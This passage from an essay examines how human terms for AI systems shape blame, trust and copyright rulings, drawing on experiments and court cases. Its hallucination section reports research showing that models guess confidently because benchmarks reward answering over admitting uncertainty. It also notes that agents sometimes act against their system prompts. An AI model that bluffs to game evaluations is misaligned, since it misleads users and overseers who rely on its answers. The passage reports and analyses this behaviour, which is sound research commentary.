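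The second study tested the wording. Some participants read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others read about the AI as an artist in its own right, with humanlike traits. The second description made people see the AI as more human and hold the AI and the technologist more responsible and the artist less. The responsibility assigned to the curator and the crowd did not clearly change. Participants also assigned the humans shares of a $400,000 total, as an award if the picture had sold at a prestigious auction house or as a fine if it had broken copyright law. The second description raised the technologist's share and lowered the artist's in both cases.

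In this experiment, describing the system in human terms led participants to shift responsibility from the artist who used it to the person who built it, though they held the artist the most responsible of the four humans under both descriptions. Some critics had expected human terms to reduce the responsibility of everyone involved. If the same pattern holds outside art, calling a system an agent could help a customer who used it carelessly and harm the company that developed it, contrary to the worry that developers use the word to escape blame.

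The money in the experiment could go only to humans, so that part could not show a shift of blame from people to the machine. The ratings could have shown one, and the technologist's rating rose. A more serious problem is that the two descriptions differed by more than a label. One involved a human artist with a tool and the other an AI artist, so a reader could reasonably infer that the human in the second story had done less of the work. Part of the shift may come from that inference. The result also may not carry over from a picture that breaks copyright law to a medical error. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that describing an AI system as an agent can change which of the humans involved people hold responsible.

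### Do human terms make people trust a product?

Critics also worry that human terms make people trust AI systems too much. Epstein and colleagues describe some evidence for this from product design. Waytz and colleagues put people in a driving simulator with an ordinary car, a self-driving car, or a self-driving car with a human name and voice. The more human the car seemed, the more people trusted it. But the voice made the car a different product. To test the effect of descriptions, researchers have to keep the product the same and change only the text about it.

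Inie and colleagues did this with sixteen invented products, arranged in eight pairs of the same type, such as two recommender systems, two AI tutors and two services for diagnosing illness online. For each product they wrote two pitches of under 80 words, one with human terms and one without. Every participant saw all eight pairs, with human terms for one product in each pair and plain wording for the other, and chose between the two. The two questions were which product the participant would be more likely to trust as a user and which would give its users better output. In the first study, 333 people answered both questions. In the second, 307 people answered only the question about their own trust and 314 only the one about output.

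Across the 954 people, human wording did not make people more likely to choose a product overall, but there were some exceptions. In the first study, when the pitches used words that present the machine as a thinker, 57% of people said they would trust the recommender system with the human wording, and 56% said the same for personal assistants. If the wording had no effect, both figures should have been close to 50%, and these differences are slightly larger than chance would usually produce. But only 53% thought the assistant with the human wording would give better output, which is well within the range of chance. Words that present the machine as an actor had even less effect for autonomous vehicles, where 52% chose the product with human wording.

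The products themselves mattered more than the wording. About two-thirds of people preferred the same one of the two recommender systems, regardless of which had the human wording. In the second study, the researchers swapped the wording between products to separate the effect of the product from the effect of the wording. They concluded that particular combinations of product and wording influenced people more than human wording as such. Age was related to which style of wording people preferred, but gender, education, socio-economic status and computer knowledge were not.

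This is good evidence against a simple rule that human terms raise trust, but the design has limits. Participants had to choose one of two products, and some said they had picked the lesser of two evils, so choosing a product did not necessarily mean trusting it. An average of zero can also hide opposite effects, for example if some people find "knows" reassuring and others find it creepy. The products also did not exist, so nobody used them. Critics mostly worry about people relying on a wrong answer from a system they use regularly, and a choice between two short advertisements can reveal little about that.

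### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

Checking a budget takes more effort than saying that one trusts a product. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured how carefully managers checked documents, varying only what the managers were told about who had drafted them. Emma Wiles, who led the work, is at Boston University, and her co-authors are at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% reported that their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% that their company listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives an example from the researchers' interviews. When something goes wrong at one company with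 an AI agent named Kevin, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in the experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another read that the author was "ALEX-3, your AI employee", and a third read that the author was Alex, a human employee. The documents were otherwise the same.

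The researchers scored how accurately the managers found the errors, taking points off for missed errors and for flagging correct passages. Managers could also ask for somebody else to review the documents. Nearly all of them did when asking was free, so the researchers added a reward for asking if a manager had found fewer than half the errors and a penalty if they had found most of them. The managers then divided 100 percentage points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leadership and the AI system.

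Among all the managers, calling the software an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The results that attracted attention come from the managers whose companies already had AI agents on their charts:

| Measure | All managers: "AI tool" | All managers: change with "AI employee" | AI on the chart: "AI tool" | AI on the chart: change with "AI employee" |
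|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0–100) | 48 | −0.4 | 44 | −7 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost money (%) | 46 | +3 | 50 | +22 |
| Accountability managers gave themselves (%) | 59 | −2 | 51 | −9 |
| Accountability managers gave the AI system (%) | 14 | +3 | 19 | +8 |

The paper's two best-known figures, a 16% fall (7 points from 44) and a 44% rise (22 points from 50), apply only to this subgroup.

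Wiles and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. A manager who has never seen an AI system on an organisational chart may regard "AI employee" as empty talk, while one who works with such a chart may take the term seriously and start to treat the draft as somebody else's work. The word "employee" alone does not explain the result, because the managers in the subgroup did not become less accurate when the author was supposedly the human Alex. It seems that they treated ALEX-3 as responsible enough to share the blame but checked its work less well than a person's.

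One reason to be careful with the subgroup results is that the subgroup was small. If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with AI on the chart, it had fewer than 200 people, or a little over 60 for each description. Another is that the evidence about accountability is weaker than the evidence about accuracy and extra reviews. When the researchers tested whether the label had a different effect at companies with AI on the chart than at other companies, the differences for accountability were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

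The researchers also couldn't assign managers to companies at random. Companies with AI on the chart were larger on average, and their managers were more junior. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and found that none of them explained the pattern. But managers who reported AI on the chart were also more likely to agree that their company presented AI as a tool, as a teammate and as a way to advance careers, and that it discouraged the use of AI (18%, against 9% of the others). Some companies may send mixed messages, but some of these managers may have tended to agree with whatever the survey asked.

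It is unclear whether the researchers planned to focus on this subgroup. The trial's public registry entry, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, does not list having AI on the chart among the characteristics that the researchers balanced across the groups. Its main outcomes do not include whom the managers held accountable. The full analysis plan may cover both, but it is not public. The entry dates the experiment to January 2026, although the draft paper gives 2025, apparently by mistake.

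The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the "tool" group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months and having done the drafting alone. A sensible manager might check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months, whatever the label. Only 78% of the "tool" group could correctly identify the author afterwards. If some managers did not take in the description, the experiment may have understated the description's effect.

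The extra requests for review can be interpreted in more than one way. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, called this behaviour "passing the buck" in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). Asking somebody else to check does create work for them. But under the experiment's rules, anyone who had found fewer than half the errors ought to ask, and the average manager found only about 42%. Managers in the subgroup who read about an AI employee made the choice that earned the reward about 17 percentage points more often than those who read about a tool. They did the first check worse, but they were more likely to get help when they needed it.

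Other people's reports of the results left out much of this. Rogelberg's article in *Fortune* presented the drop in accuracy as if it applied to everyone who had read about an AI employee. It also reported that this group worried more about AI replacing them, but the March draft of the paper found no effect of the label on worries about job security. In the draft's survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee did tend to worry more about their jobs and have less trust in how the company would use AI. That is a correlation, and workplaces where managers worry more may differ in other ways.

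BCG's own summary, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), states that managers found 18% fewer errors and also doesn't mention the subgroup. The 18% is probably the relative drop in the share of planted errors that managers found, which fell by about 7 points from roughly 39%. Krass, by contrast, reported that the overall differences were not statistically significant. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, an article about a version of the paper from July 2026, also attributes the 16% drop to the subgroup and says that the label barely mattered for most managers.

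### Votes and laws

Wording can change whom people hold responsible, at least under some conditions, and its effect on trust is mixed. Its effect on political decisions about AI is much harder to judge, because Epstein and colleagues, Inie and colleagues, and Wiles and colleagues did not ask participants to vote, choose a law or decide a court case. Epstein and colleagues came closest by having people divide up a fine for breaking copyright law, but they were studying the public's sense of responsibility, not legal liability. A juror would also hear lawyers for both sides argue about the wording, and would have to follow a judge's instructions about who can be liable.

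The crime experiments did measure policy preferences, but the metaphor's effect was small and did not always replicate. The experiments also suggest that wording may matter less than topic. In the two experiments where Steen and colleagues recorded people's views beforehand, reading about rising crime shifted preferences towards enforcement, while the metaphor made no detectable difference. A run of news stories about AI accidents could likewise affect support for regulation more than the choice between "agent" and "program" in those stories.

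A researcher could test the wording by asking voters about a bill that makes companies pay for damage caused by their AI systems, calling each system an "AI agent" in one version and an "automated program" in the other. Keeping everything else the same would be difficult. In their work on crime, Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that "problem" is not a neutral substitute for "beast" or "virus", because the change also affects how vivid and alarming the sentence is. With AI, someone who reads "agent" may also correctly infer that the software can act without asking, and want stricter rules for that reason. Both versions of the bill would therefore have to explain what the software can do before naming it.

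## Does calling it "learning" settle whether AI companies must pay for training data?

People in an experiment can tick a box without explaining themselves, but judges have to publish their reasons. Lawsuits are therefore a good place to see what a human term does in a real decision, and "learning" has come up in several of them. AI companies built their models from huge collections of books, articles, pictures and songs, usually without asking the people who made them, and many of those people have sued. One defence of the companies depends on the word:

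1. People may read books and learn from them without a licence.
2. AI models learn from books.
3. So AI companies may train models on books without a licence.

President Donald Trump compared AI training to human learning in a July 2025 speech about his AI policy. He said that a person who reads a book or an article gains knowledge without breaking copyright law or having to make a deal with every content provider. According to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, AI companies frequently argue that copying works for training is no different from using them to teach people. Trump and the companies made the comparison openly, so their opponents could dispute it.

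The argument has two problems even if models learn exactly as people do. First, copyright law restricts copying, and learning is not an exception to it. A student who photocopies a whole library to study has still broken the law. Second, the first statement is about people, the second is about models and the third is about companies. A human reader gets the book, learns from it and benefits, whereas with AI the company gets the book and benefits, and only the model "learns".

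### What a reader does and what a company does

The comparison between a reader and an AI company breaks down in at least five places:

- A person can learn everything in a novel without copying it, but a company has to copy a text to train a model on it. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, a case that three authors brought against the maker of the Claude models, describes several rounds of copying. Anthropic allegedly downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. It also bought printed books in bulk, mostly used ones, took them apart and scanned them. Its engineers allegedly copied books again when they cleaned the text and prepared it for training.
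- Someone who reads a book a week for sixty years gets through about 3,000.
- A person who has learned to write needs months or years for each book, while a model can produce a text of that length in minutes.
- Nobody owns a person who has learned something, but a company owns its model and can sell access to it. Meta, the owner of Facebook, lets people download its Llama models for free, yet it estimated that generative AI would bring it between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.
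- A reader who becomes a writer adds one competitor to the market. Millions of people can use the same model to write competing books.

The word "learning" doesn't bring copying or ownership to mind, because human learning normally involves neither. It is compatible with competition, since novelists learn from earlier novelists and compete with some of them. But it doesn't indicate how much competition to expect, and readers are likely to assume a human amount without thinking about it.

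Calling it "learning" is also partly accurate. Copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas or style, so a person who picks up a novelist's way of building suspense owes the novelist nothing. Most of what a language model takes from any one book is of this general kind, which the word "copying" doesn't convey.

### The model as a collage

People who want the companies to pay use their own metaphor, in which a model is a store of copies. The Institute for Law & AI describes lawsuits over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney in which the plaintiffs called the systems "essentially sophisticated collage tools". They said that the models held compressed copies of the training pictures and that each output was a mash-up of them. Record companies told the U.S. Copyright Office much the same about their recordings, and Universal Music compared a model to a camera or video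 recorder that arrives "pre-loaded" with other people's work. If a model is a store of copies, the company that sells it should obviously pay for them.

The collage comparison leaves out how little of most works anyone can extract from a model. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors' lawsuit over Llama, experts used prompts designed to make the model repeat its training data, but it never produced more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. The comparison also fails to explain how a model can correct the grammar of an email written this morning. Critics of the collage comparison instead likened the model to an "art inspector" who takes every possible measurement of a painting, which implies that training either falls outside copyright or is a permitted use. But their comparison leaves out that a model, unlike an inspector, can go on to produce millions of images.

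Sometimes, though, a model contains a recoverable text. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and only reflect what they have learned from the whole collection. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court rejected this defence. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics largely intact, so the judges held that the models contained reproductions of them. They also held that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover these reproductions.

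The judges called what had happened "memorisation", a word as human as "learning". A person who memorises a song has not made a copy in the legal sense, so taking the word at face value would have helped OpenAI. The judges instead asked whether the lyrics were fixed in the model in a form that someone could retrieve, and the answer did not depend on the word they used.

The ruling came from a court of first instance and concerned nine songs. A model is more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in its training data, as popular lyrics do, than a novel that appears once or twice. The same model can therefore resemble a store for some works and a student for others, so neither comparison is reliable for all works.

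### The Copyright Office rejects two descriptions

In the United States, the main question has been whether training is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. The first factor favours the defendant more when the use is transformative, meaning it adds something new with a further purpose instead of replacing the original. Whether the defendant or its machine learned anything is not one of the factors.

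In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, published a draft of its report on AI training. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* rejects the comparison with human learning on two grounds. First, the law does not excuse everything a person does to learn, and a student has to buy or borrow a lawful copy. Second, the comparison ignores differences that matter to copyright. People keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and memories, while developers make perfect copies and end up with a model that can create "at superhuman speed and scale".

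The report is equally critical of a more mechanical description. Several companies had said that training is "non-expressive" because it only analyses statistical relationships between words. The Office answered that a model takes in how authors select and arrange words in sentences, paragraphs and whole documents, which is "the essence of linguistic expression". Meta used both descriptions in one submission, writing that the process behind generative AI is "similar to human learning" and that the purpose of the models was to extract statistical information about language. Both descriptions can be true at the level of engineering, and Meta concluded from each that it did not have to pay.

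The Office rejected both descriptions but still concluded that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative. It saw this as a matter of degree. A model that moderates online comments has little in common with the books in its training data, while a model that trains on a cartoon and then makes pictures of its characters is hardly transformative.

According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *US Copyright Office Issues Report Addressing Use of Copyrighted Material* (2025), Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, the day after the report appeared. He had dismissed the Librarian of Congress two days earlier, so the timing alone does not show that the report was the reason.

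### Schoolchildren in two courtrooms

A month later, two federal judges in Northern California took opposite views of the comparison within two days. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup called the use of books to train models "quintessentially transformative". IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training of LLMs with Authors' Works 'Quintessentially Transformative'* (2025) quotes him comparing Anthropic's models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", who studies earlier works to create something different.

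Alsup used a similar comparison to answer the authors' fear that books written with AI would flood the market and compete with theirs. He said they might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works". He thought the law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* quotes this line alongside the other judge's view.

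Alsup accepted that readers may have to pay to get hold of a text in the first place, but he found it unthinkable to charge them again each time they read it, remembered it or drew on it in their own writing. Taken seriously, his comparison therefore means that a company should pay for one copy and no more. Anthropic had done this for the books it bought and scanned, and Alsup held that its use of them was fair use. Authors would get nothing when a company bought their books second-hand, but they also get nothing when a human reader does.

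Alsup reached the opposite conclusion about the pirated books, which Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. All four fair use factors counted against the company there, even for books that it later used in training or paid for. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which Mills (2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*) says a court approved in July 2026. Mills calls the settlement a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Alsup had already ruled that the training itself was lawful, and Anthropic's exposure came from the pirated library. Calling the training "learning" did not excuse the piracy, just as learning from a stolen textbook does not excuse a student's theft.

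Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* on 25 June 2025. He quoted Alsup's sentence about schoolchildren and called it an "inapt analogy". He argued that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He was concerned about market dilution, in which new works reduce sales of the originals without copying their text. He thought that Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* would keep selling whatever AI produced, but that lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would not, and that fewer people would then write biographies.

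Yet Chhabria ruled for Meta. The authors had presented no evidence that Llama would dilute the market for their books. They mainly argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their text and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, and he called both arguments "clear losers". He stressed that he had not found Meta's conduct lawful, only that these thirteen authors had made the wrong arguments.

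A group of law professors supporting the authors also compared a model training on a book to a person reading one, but as a reason to make Meta pay. They argued that reading is what books are for, so a company whose model reads a book is using it for its ordinary purpose, and the use is not transformative. Chhabria had rejected the comparison when it favored Meta, and he rejected this version too, because predicting missing words billions or trillions of times "is not how a human reads a book".

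He did all this while using human terms freely. He wrote that language models "learn to understand language" and described their "memory", though he put "trained" in quotation marks at the start. A judge can evidently use a word in its technical sense without accepting arguments based on its everyday sense.

Rightsholders were pleased with Chhabria's criticism. Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls the schoolchildren comparison absurd because of AI's speed, scale and ability to memorise works. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) takes the other side and doubts the theory of market dilution, arguing that AI has so far tended to enhance human research and creative work more than replace it. Sales figures could help settle the disagreement about market dilution, but not the one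 about whether models are like children.

### A machine that learned and a company that lost

On 29 September 2026, an American appeals court ruled for the first time on copying for AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a rival service that would answer questions with passages from the opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, many with questions copied from headnotes.

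In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the program had to learn what made an opinion responsive to a question. She explained in a footnote that such software improves by analysing examples, "effectively learning to recognize patterns". She still called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and ruled against ROSS.

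ROSS argued that its users never saw the headnotes, which served only to train the system. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the court focused instead on the purpose of the product. Westlaw and ROSS both used headnotes to help people find relevant law, so ROSS's use was "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from some ten million free court opinions, but using the headnotes was quicker. The court replied that "ease is not a justification for copying". It also found harm to the market, because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

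Some accounts overstate the ruling's reach. Mills's headline suggests that training can't be fair use wherever a market for licences exists. The title of Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the view of the rightsholders' group that Madigan writes for. But ROSS's system wrote nothing of its own and competed directly with the source of its training data, whereas a general chatbot writes new text and doesn't compete directly with most novels. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, and that copyright lawyers expected its reasoning to be tested in pending cases almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use.

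### Did the comparison decide any case?

The results do not follow the judges' attitudes to the comparison:

| Decision | Comparison with human learning | Main reason for the result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz*, on training | Alsup accepted it | New purpose, and no claim that outputs copied the books | Anthropic |
| *Bartz*, on the pirated library | It did not help Anthropic | Anthropic took books that it could have bought | Authors |
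| *Kadrey* | Chhabria rejected it | No evidence of harm to the market | Meta |
| *GEMA* | OpenAI relied on "learned" without success | Users could retrieve the lyrics | GEMA |
| *ROSS* | The court used "learn" only in its technical sense | Same purpose, and a competing product | Thomson Reuters |

The comparison to schoolchildren probably mattered most in Alsup's reasoning about the market. Without the schoolchildren, his answer is that copyright law isn't concerned with a product that lets millions of people write competing books. That is less obvious than his version, and a reader would want a reason for it.

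Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, argues that copyright protects an author's expression and not an author's market, so a new book that copies nothing is lawful competition no matter how many such books appear. Matthew Sag is a copyright scholar who has argued for more than a decade that copying of this general kind is fair. His argument doesn't rely on comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren, so Judge Alsup could have reached the same result without that comparison, though nobody can tell whether he would have. The comparison made a disputed step look easy, which is a smaller effect than deciding the case.

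The U.S. Department of Justice also made the argument about competition, in a brief it filed on 1 September 2026 in the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. The Department still used the word "learn", describing training as a process "to learn and act on statistical patterns in written text", but it also stated its political reasons openly. According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), the Department said that AI matters to national security, and that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, which would leave them in control of the market. It called market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) quotes the Department's warning that paid licensing would put American AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage".

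These claims can be challenged in a way that "models learn" cannot. Chhabria had already called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. He wrote that a company that loses on fair use can usually continue if it pays for a licence, and that if books are as necessary as the companies say, they will find a way to pay for them. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but found the process harder than it had expected, partly because publishers often did not hold the rights and no organisation licensed them on behalf of authors. Sag thinks this difficulty is decisive, since collective licences can work for millions of works but not billions.

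Congress and the courts therefore have a real choice, which is partly about money and administration. They could let companies train for free, make them buy one copy, or require licences, and each option would affect authors and small developers differently. The argument that "people learn from books too" leaves out these options, which may matter more in a speech than in a courtroom, where the other side's lawyers can answer it.

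### Training a human

The word "training" has also been used in an argument about electricity. At a summit in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to complaints about the energy needed to train AI models by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". Pease, Ackerman and Murray-Rust point out in *God, Servant, Master or Friend?* that he had earlier warned against anthropomorphising AI and said people should think of such systems as "tools", not "creatures". They believe he compared AI to people to answer worries about energy, and to tools to resist regulation.

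The two remarks do not strictly contradict each other. One can compare the energy use of a person and a machine without believing the machine is a creature, just as one can compare a horse with a tractor. Altman also has a fair point that anyone who asks whether AI uses too much energy should say what it is replacing.

Using "train" for both people and AI models makes raising a person and building a model look like two ways of producing the same thing. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so twenty years of life take about 17.5 megawatt-hours, not counting the energy needed to grow and transport the food. But that energy keeps a person alive, and almost none of it goes to preparing them to answer questions. Parents would feed their children whether or not a model existed, so the model's electricity is additional unless people have fewer children because of AI. The comparison also leaves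 out the decision that Altman's critics wanted to discuss, which is how much electricity data centres should get and who should pay for it.

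## Who answers when an AI "decides" or "hallucinates"?

The judges in the copyright cases could set the word "learning" aside because lawyers on both sides were arguing about it. Critics expect human terms to do more damage in disputes about accidents and mistakes, because "the AI decided" already seems to name whoever is responsible. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that responsibility looks vaguer when a system is said to have "decided" than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations.

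Some laws also attribute decisions to AI systems. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first enacted, covered systems that make a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, or that are a substantial factor in making one. The European Union's AI Act lists decisions among the things an AI system can generate. But both laws also put duties on companies, which Colorado's called developers and deployers and the EU's calls providers and deployers. In laws like these, the word "decision" helps define which systems the law covers, while other clauses establish who is responsible for them.

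In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared how eleven laws, official guidelines and company documents describe agentic AI, meaning systems built around AI agents. The government of New South Wales, for instance, tells its staff that agents can "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". Osmond and Jego argue that regulators who picture a deliberating machine will examine its judgement, even though the harm an agent can do depends on engineering decisions, such as which databases it can open and which commands it can run. The UK's data protection regulator warned that an agent might have access to more personal data than it needs. Osmond and Jego reply that this happens when a developer fails to restrict access, and that the software does not widen its own purpose.

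They make a similar point about "learn". Most agents run on a model that no longer changes, and their "memory" is stored text that other software adds to the model's input. A regulator who took "learns" literally might demand a new safety assessment for a system that had stayed the same, and never ask what the developer chose to store.

Some of their claims are too strong. They write that the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, strictly limits what an agent can do, but the prompt is only text and models sometimes act against it. They also say that a developer cannot foresee an agent's individual steps, which makes it harder to trace everything back to the developer's choices. Their proposed definition also uses human terms, describing a system "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

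### One refusal, five choices

Suppose a bank tells a customer that its AI has decided not to give her a $10,000 loan. Brookings lists the kinds of choice that people make before and after such an output, and the invented case shows how much room each of them leaves:

| Choice | What the bank did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Trained the model on its own past borrowers | Added people it had turned down who then repaid another lender |
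| Objective | Had the model estimate the risk of default within two years | Had it estimate whether the customer would repay in the end |
| Threshold | Refused anyone with a risk above 8% | Refused anyone with a risk above 10% |
| Deployment | Used the model for every application | Used it only for small loans |
| Use of the output | Sent the refusal automatically | Asked a loan officer to look at close cases |

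The model puts this customer's risk of default at 9%. If the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that a customer repays and loses $9,000 on one that a customer doesn't, it breaks even at a risk of 10%. At 9% it would make $100 on an average loan (0.91 × $1,000 − 0.09 × $9,000). Somebody at the bank wanted a margin of safety, perhaps for good reasons, and set the cutoff at 8%. The software compared the customer's risk with the cutoff and turned her down. One can call that deciding, but if she complains, it will probably be about the cutoff or the data, and people chose both.

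The breakdown explains less when the system is an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps. People still chose its objective and permissions, but perhaps no one chose the step that caused the harm.

### Where false statements come from

"Hallucination" raises the same problem differently, because it sounds like something nobody decides. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced models' confident, plausible falsehoods to two stages of development. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

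In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. With enough examples it learns to spell correctly, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's. Yet a sentence that begins "She was born on" normally continues with a date, so the model produces one.

Kalai and colleagues proved that some errors of this kind will occur even if the training text contains no mistakes. They compared producing a true statement with what should be an easier task, telling true statements from false ones in a test that is half true and half false. Any language model can take this test, if one counts it as judging a statement true when it gives that statement a high enough probability. The two error rates are then related:

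> share of false statements ≥ 2 × share of test items misjudged − (number of true answers ÷ number of false answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are off overall, and is usually small after the first stage. A model with no information about someone's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability. It cannot tell the true date from the others, so it gets half the test wrong. There is one true answer for 364 false ones, and δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a blind guess is wrong.

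The same reasoning gives a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then after the first stage of training a model should state a false birthday at least 20% of the time. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times.

None of this makes false statements inevitable, since a model can answer "I don't know". Developers use the second stage of training partly to make models more truthful, and it helps. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining problem to how developers compare models. Most of the popular tests mark each answer right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake.

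Imagine two models taking a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers. On the other 40, each has a hunch that is right 30% of the time. One model always answers, and the other admits when it is unsure:

| | Always answers | Admits when it is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong | 28 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 |
| Score if mistakes cost nothing | 72 | 60 |
| Score if each mistake costs a point | 44 | 60 |

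The model that guesses scores higher under the usual marking and lower once mistakes are penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three points, more than 75%.

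OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks first by correct answers, although it was wrong almost three times as often. Deducting a twentieth of a point per mistake would reverse the order.

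Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*, also tested a simple remedy on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer mistakes but also gave fewer correct answers, so a company that cared about its ranking would have had a reason not to use the remedy. The researchers propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to it.

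### The threshold behind the medical word

A developer therefore has to decide how sure a model should be before it answers, much as the bank had to decide how much risk to accept. Keeping the usual marking is also a decision, and it sets the threshold at zero. People could reasonably disagree about the right threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Users might also dislike a chatbot that declines half of their questions, and a company that sells subscriptions has to consider that.

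"Hallucination" does not suggest a threshold. A patient does not choose to hallucinate, and usually nobody else chooses it either, so the natural response is to wait for a cure. But "guess", the word Kalai and colleagues use to explain hallucination, is a human term too. They compare models to students who bluff in an exam, and the comparison is useful because an examiner can change the marking. A more mechanical phrase such as "false output" would be more accurate than "hallucination" but would reveal just as little about the marking.

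The exam comparison understates OpenAI's responsibility, because students have to accept the marking they are given, whereas OpenAI chooses which scores to aim for and could penalise mistakes in its own training whatever the public rankings do. Blaming the rankings spreads the responsibility over a whole industry.

False statements also have causes unrelated to marking. Brookings objects that "hallucination" covers several different problems, including missing source material, unclear prompts and training data that somebody has tampered with. A different person is responsible for each. If a shop's chatbot misstates the returns policy because nobody gave it the current one, the shop is more at fault than the developer. People who pass on a false statement may also be held responsible. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing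 fake court rulings generated by ChatGPT and then stood by those rulings.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attempt to blame a machine came in a small claim in British Columbia, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it linked to a page saying that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused the reduction, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

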